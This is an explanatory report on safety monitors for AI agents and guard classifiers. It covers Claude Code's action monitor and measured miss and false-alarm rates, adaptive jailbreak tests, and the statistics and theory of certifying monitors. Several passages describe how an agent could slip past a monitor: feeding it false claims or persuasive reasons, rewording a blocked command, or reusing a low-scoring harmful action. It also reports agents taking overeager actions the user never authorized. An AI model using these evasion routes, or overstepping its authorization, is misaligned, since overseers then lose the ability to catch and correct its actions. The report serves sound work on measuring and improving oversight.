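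A false statement, such as a claim that a server is only used for testing, can steer the monitor without containing an instruction. The typed outputs that Jacob and colleagues use to stop injected instructions do not prevent this. The agent can also mislead the monitor by offering a persuasive reason for a bad action.

Anthropic therefore removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls, so Claude Code's monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Anthropic restored the removed text, the monitor did worse on overeager actions. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

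With this protection, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The agent could also still influence the monitor through the commands it writes, since the monitor reads them.

### Miss rates on fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a list of inputs with known answers that stays the same whatever the monitor does. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

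In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on reasoning and answers that four other models wrote in response. The table shows the guard with the best combined score on each kind of text.

| Text | Best guard | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard-8B | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| Reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.65% | 15.77% |
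| Final answers | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.60% | 14.76% |

Some results were much worse than these averages. When the original prompt was disguised with a simple code, PolyGuard-8B's combined score on reasoning fell from 82.57% to 15.25%, and YuFeng-XGuard-8B's fell from 84.26% to 38.85%.

The correct answers are also uncertain, because three language models set most of them by majority vote. If all three overlooked something harmful, a guard that passed it would count as correct.

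Anthropic measured Claude Code's monitor with its one-word first stage alone and with the reasoning stage added.

| Stages used | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Missed, 52 real dangerous actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. It cannot reduce misses, because it receives only actions that the first stage has flagged. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, since nine misses in 52 give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%.

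Later tests of the same product gave quite different miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands. The monitor blocked 937, so it missed 11%.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a separate stress test with 128 scenarios, which varied how much a command affected and how risky the environment was. Claude Code let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, or 81%. Some of these never reached the monitor, since Claude Code allows certain actions, such as edits inside the project, without asking it. Among actions of the kind that the monitor reviews, the miss rate was 70.3%. This is a second-hand account, so it deserves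 less weight than Anthropic's own figures, but it suggests how far a miss rate can move when the inputs change.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the nonprofit SecureBio in which the protected model refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The protected model allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures describe the whole system rather than the monitors alone, because the refusals include the model's own.

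### Tests in which the attacker adapts

In an adaptive test, the attackers see what fails and try something else. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both fixed and adaptive tests of the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fixed set contained about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. On this set, about 1.4% of attacks got past the paper's best linear probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations.

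In the adaptive tests, people tried to find a single strategy that would make the protected model answer eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
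| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The last system did best and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. But the intervals were calculated as if attempts were independent, and they all overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Experts outside the main program also found strategies that worked against the two-stage system on all the questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

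One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measures how much work it took to find a weakness. It is not a miss rate, because someone who has found a strategy that works can reuse it until the developer fixes the problem.

Fixes can also introduce new errors. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's monitor, shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, and retested the monitor after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

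OpenAI does not expect its searches to find every weakness. It used about 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra and found new ways past the safeguards, which it then addressed. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI still thinks some broadly reusable attacks probably exist for any model based on deep learning.

### What a test with no misses shows

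If a monitor misses a share p of harmful actions, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Harmful actions tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The top row is a realistic case. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI calls an apparent drop in one monitoring score "highly uncertain" because each result was based on only two to five positive cases.

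The trials also have to be independent. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code with the monitor on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Treating all 720 as independent gives an upper bound of 0.42% on the attack success rate, but ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to 4.1%. The test is also weak evidence about the monitor, because only 0.09% of attacks worked on the latest Claude models without it.

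A monitor that misses nothing in 3,000 independent trials could still have a true miss rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who can make 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

Random testing is particularly likely to miss rare failures. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, trained language models on made-up secrets and recorded each model's answers to every one of 4,096 prompts about a secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of those cases. If only one prompt leaks, a tester must try 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it.

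### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose agents take 10 million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It would hold about 50,000 harmless actions. If it catches 95 of the harmful ones, only about one in 530 held actions is harmful. For half of the held actions to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%.

This problem doesn't show up in test sets because they contain so many harmful examples. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, 57% of the prompts were unsafe, so about 93% of the prompts that PolyGuard-8B flagged were unsafe. If the error rates stayed the same but only one action in 100,000 were harmful, about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

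Sending every hold to a person would probably not solve this. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. In the study with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Claude Code instead returns each hold to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. A person takes over after three holds in a row or 20 in a session. This makes false alarms much less disruptive, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more chances. If the agent only reworded a dangerous command, and the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each version, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a monitor that catches one version is likely to catch the next.

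### Why several monitors may not help much

A designer might run three monitors and follow the majority. If each errs 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or 0.7%. If all three always err on the same actions, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single monitor.

A safer rule allows an action only if every monitor outputs "no". If their errors were independent, the three monitors together would miss about one harmful action in 8,000, but they would hold 14% of harmless ones. If all three wrongly output "no" for the same 1% of harmful actions, adding similar monitors cannot bring the miss rate below 1%, and an attacker will look for those actions.

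*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and the average correlation between two voters is ρ, the share of voters who are right has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

As N grows, the variance shrinks toward zero if the voters are uncorrelated, but levels off at p(1 − p)ρ if they have correlation ρ. N correlated voters give the same variance as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine voters with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters.

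*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models had only about two effective votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model panels judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. *SLMJury* tested whether models could recognize correct answers, so panels may do better or worse at recognizing harm.

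Agreement between monitors is weak evidence that they are right. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that share a consistent error never contradict each other, so an upper bound on their error rate based on how often they agree can be too low.

Monitors that work in different ways share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the predictions of two separate classifiers were more correlated with each other than their probe's predictions were with those of a separate classifier. Averaging the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, and used less compute. They chose the weights for averaging on the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

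### Conformal prediction and its weak point

Conformal prediction is a method for setting a threshold so that the miss rate stays below a chosen limit δ, even if the monitor is poor. The developer collects n harmful actions and has the monitor score each one for harm. The developer then rounds δ(n + 1) down to a whole number k and holds every action that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest of these scores.

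With 999 examples and a limit of 5%, k is 50. Adding a new harmful action makes 1,000 scores. If the action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The action passes only if its score is among the 50 lowest, which happens at most 5% of the time.

This result needs no assumptions about how the model works. But with Anthropic's 52 real dangerous actions, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 53, or 1.9%, and that requires setting the threshold at the lowest score any of them received. A poor monitor would then hold nearly every action, since the method does not limit false alarms. The 5% limit is also an average over all harmful actions, so if a tenth of them were data leaks, the monitor could miss half the leaks and still meet it.

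The method assumes exchangeability, meaning the new action is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking among the examples. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing an action because its score is low. Someone who finds one harmful action below the threshold can submit it repeatedly, and it will pass every time. A new version of the agent can also break the assumption by making different mistakes.

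### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change of a specified kind can alter the verdict on a particular input. For example, suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a text. The developer runs the monitor on the full text and on the 20 versions made by removing one to 20 tokens from the end, and holds the action if any of the 21 answers is "yes". If the monitor would answer "yes" to the original text, the developer will hold the action whichever tokens the attacker adds, because one of the 21 versions is the original.

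This is a hard guarantee about the verdict itself if the monitor always returns the same answer for the same input. But it applies only to texts the monitor judges correctly without the added tokens, and developers can usually only estimate how many such texts there are. It also does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole text.

The number of versions the developer has to check rises quickly as the attacker gets more freedom to change the text. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting text has 100 tokens, that number is 166,751.

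Shell commands are especially awkward because a small change can make a harmless command dangerous. A command that deletes the folder /home/ana/build may be fine, but if its last few tokens are cut off, it deletes all of /home. The monitor would correctly answer "yes" to the shortened version, and the consumer would hold the harmless original.

### Proof over every input

Showing that a system leaks a secret is much easier than showing that it never does. Someone can confirm a leak by running the model on the prompt that causes it and looking at the output. Ruling out leaks requires an argument that covers every permitted prompt, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

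Feng and Stiller make this difference precise using two classes of yes-or-no problems. In NP, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP, every "no" answer has one. "Does any prompt leak?" is in NP because a leaking prompt proves that the answer is "yes". The same prompt proves that the answer to "Is the system free of leaks?" is "no", so that question is in co-NP.

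They prove that certifying a deterministic system is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in co-NP. Given a logical formula, they build a small program that outputs a secret exactly when the prompt encodes values that make the formula true. Certifying that this program never leaks therefore means proving that no values make the formula true. So unless NP = co-NP, some leak-free systems have no short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most researchers doubt that NP = co-NP, but nobody has settled the question.

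The same argument applies to a monitor if a program can recognize harmful actions. The search is then for a harmful action for which the monitor outputs "no", rather than for a prompt that makes a model leak. One such action proves that the monitor is unsafe, but in general there is no short proof that no such action exists.

A one-word verdict makes the probability of a leak easier to calculate. When a model samples many tokens in a row, the calculation can require counting a huge number of possible outcomes, even for one prompt. If the only random step is a single draw from a list of probabilities that a program can compute, the program can read the probability of a leak from that list. Feng and Stiller show that certification is then back in co-NP, provided the sampler actually follows the listed probabilities, which a faulty one would not.

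These results concern the hardest cases, so they do not rule out a proof for a particular monitor. Feng and Stiller describe a simplified kind of attention model that a program can certify in a reasonable time. In this kind of model, tokens interact only locally until one final step. The problem becomes co-NP-complete again with two layers in which every token can draw on all earlier ones, and large language models have many such layers.

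If the set of inputs is small, a developer can test them all, as Feng and Stiller did with their 4,096 prompts. But their result depended on how the computer ran the model. Of the 48 combinations of model and secret, 31 leaked when they processed prompts in batches of eight, and 30 leaked when they processed the same prompts one at a time. A complete test therefore certifies the model only under the conditions of the test.

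### Why "harmful" is hard to define

A proof about a monitor needs an exact rule that separates harmful actions from harmless ones. Claude Code's mistakes show why such a rule is hard to write. A user who says "clean up the PR" wants the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but may not want it to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to correct this kind of misjudgment by changing the monitor's instructions and found no version that did more good than harm.

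Harm also depends on facts outside the command. Uploading code to a company's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one can be a serious leak. Anthropic now gives the monitor information about who can see the destination, but a designer cannot list every fact that might matter. The right answer sometimes depends on who is asking. OpenAI blocks help with some biology experiments for most users but allows it for research organizations it has vetted.

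If a developer had an exact rule that a program could apply quickly, the program could check each action directly. Similarly, Feng and Stiller argue that a trusted filter that replaces every leaking output with a safe one gives a guarantee against leaks without any proof about the model.

Rules like this are possible for narrow properties:

- The agent never deletes a branch on a given list.
- The agent never connects to a server outside a given list.
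- The agent never writes a file outside the project folder.

The safest place to enforce such rules is where the action takes effect, for example on the code server or in the operating system. Checking the text of a command is not enough, because a script can assemble another command while it runs, and no program can predict what every script will do. Many Claude Code users had written rules that allowed any Python command. Those rules are exact, but they permit almost anything, so Claude Code suspends them while the monitor is in use.

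An exact rule can still be too narrow. In Feng and Stiller's experiments, an output counts as a leak if it contains the secret as written or in one common encoding, so a model that passed on every prompt could still reveal the secret in another encoding. Blocking all connections to outside servers would stop the agent from sending them the secret in any form, but it would also prevent many useful tasks.

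In the branch example, a server rule can protect the listed branches, but it cannot determine whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include the others. The monitor has to decide that, and developers can only estimate how often its decision is wrong.
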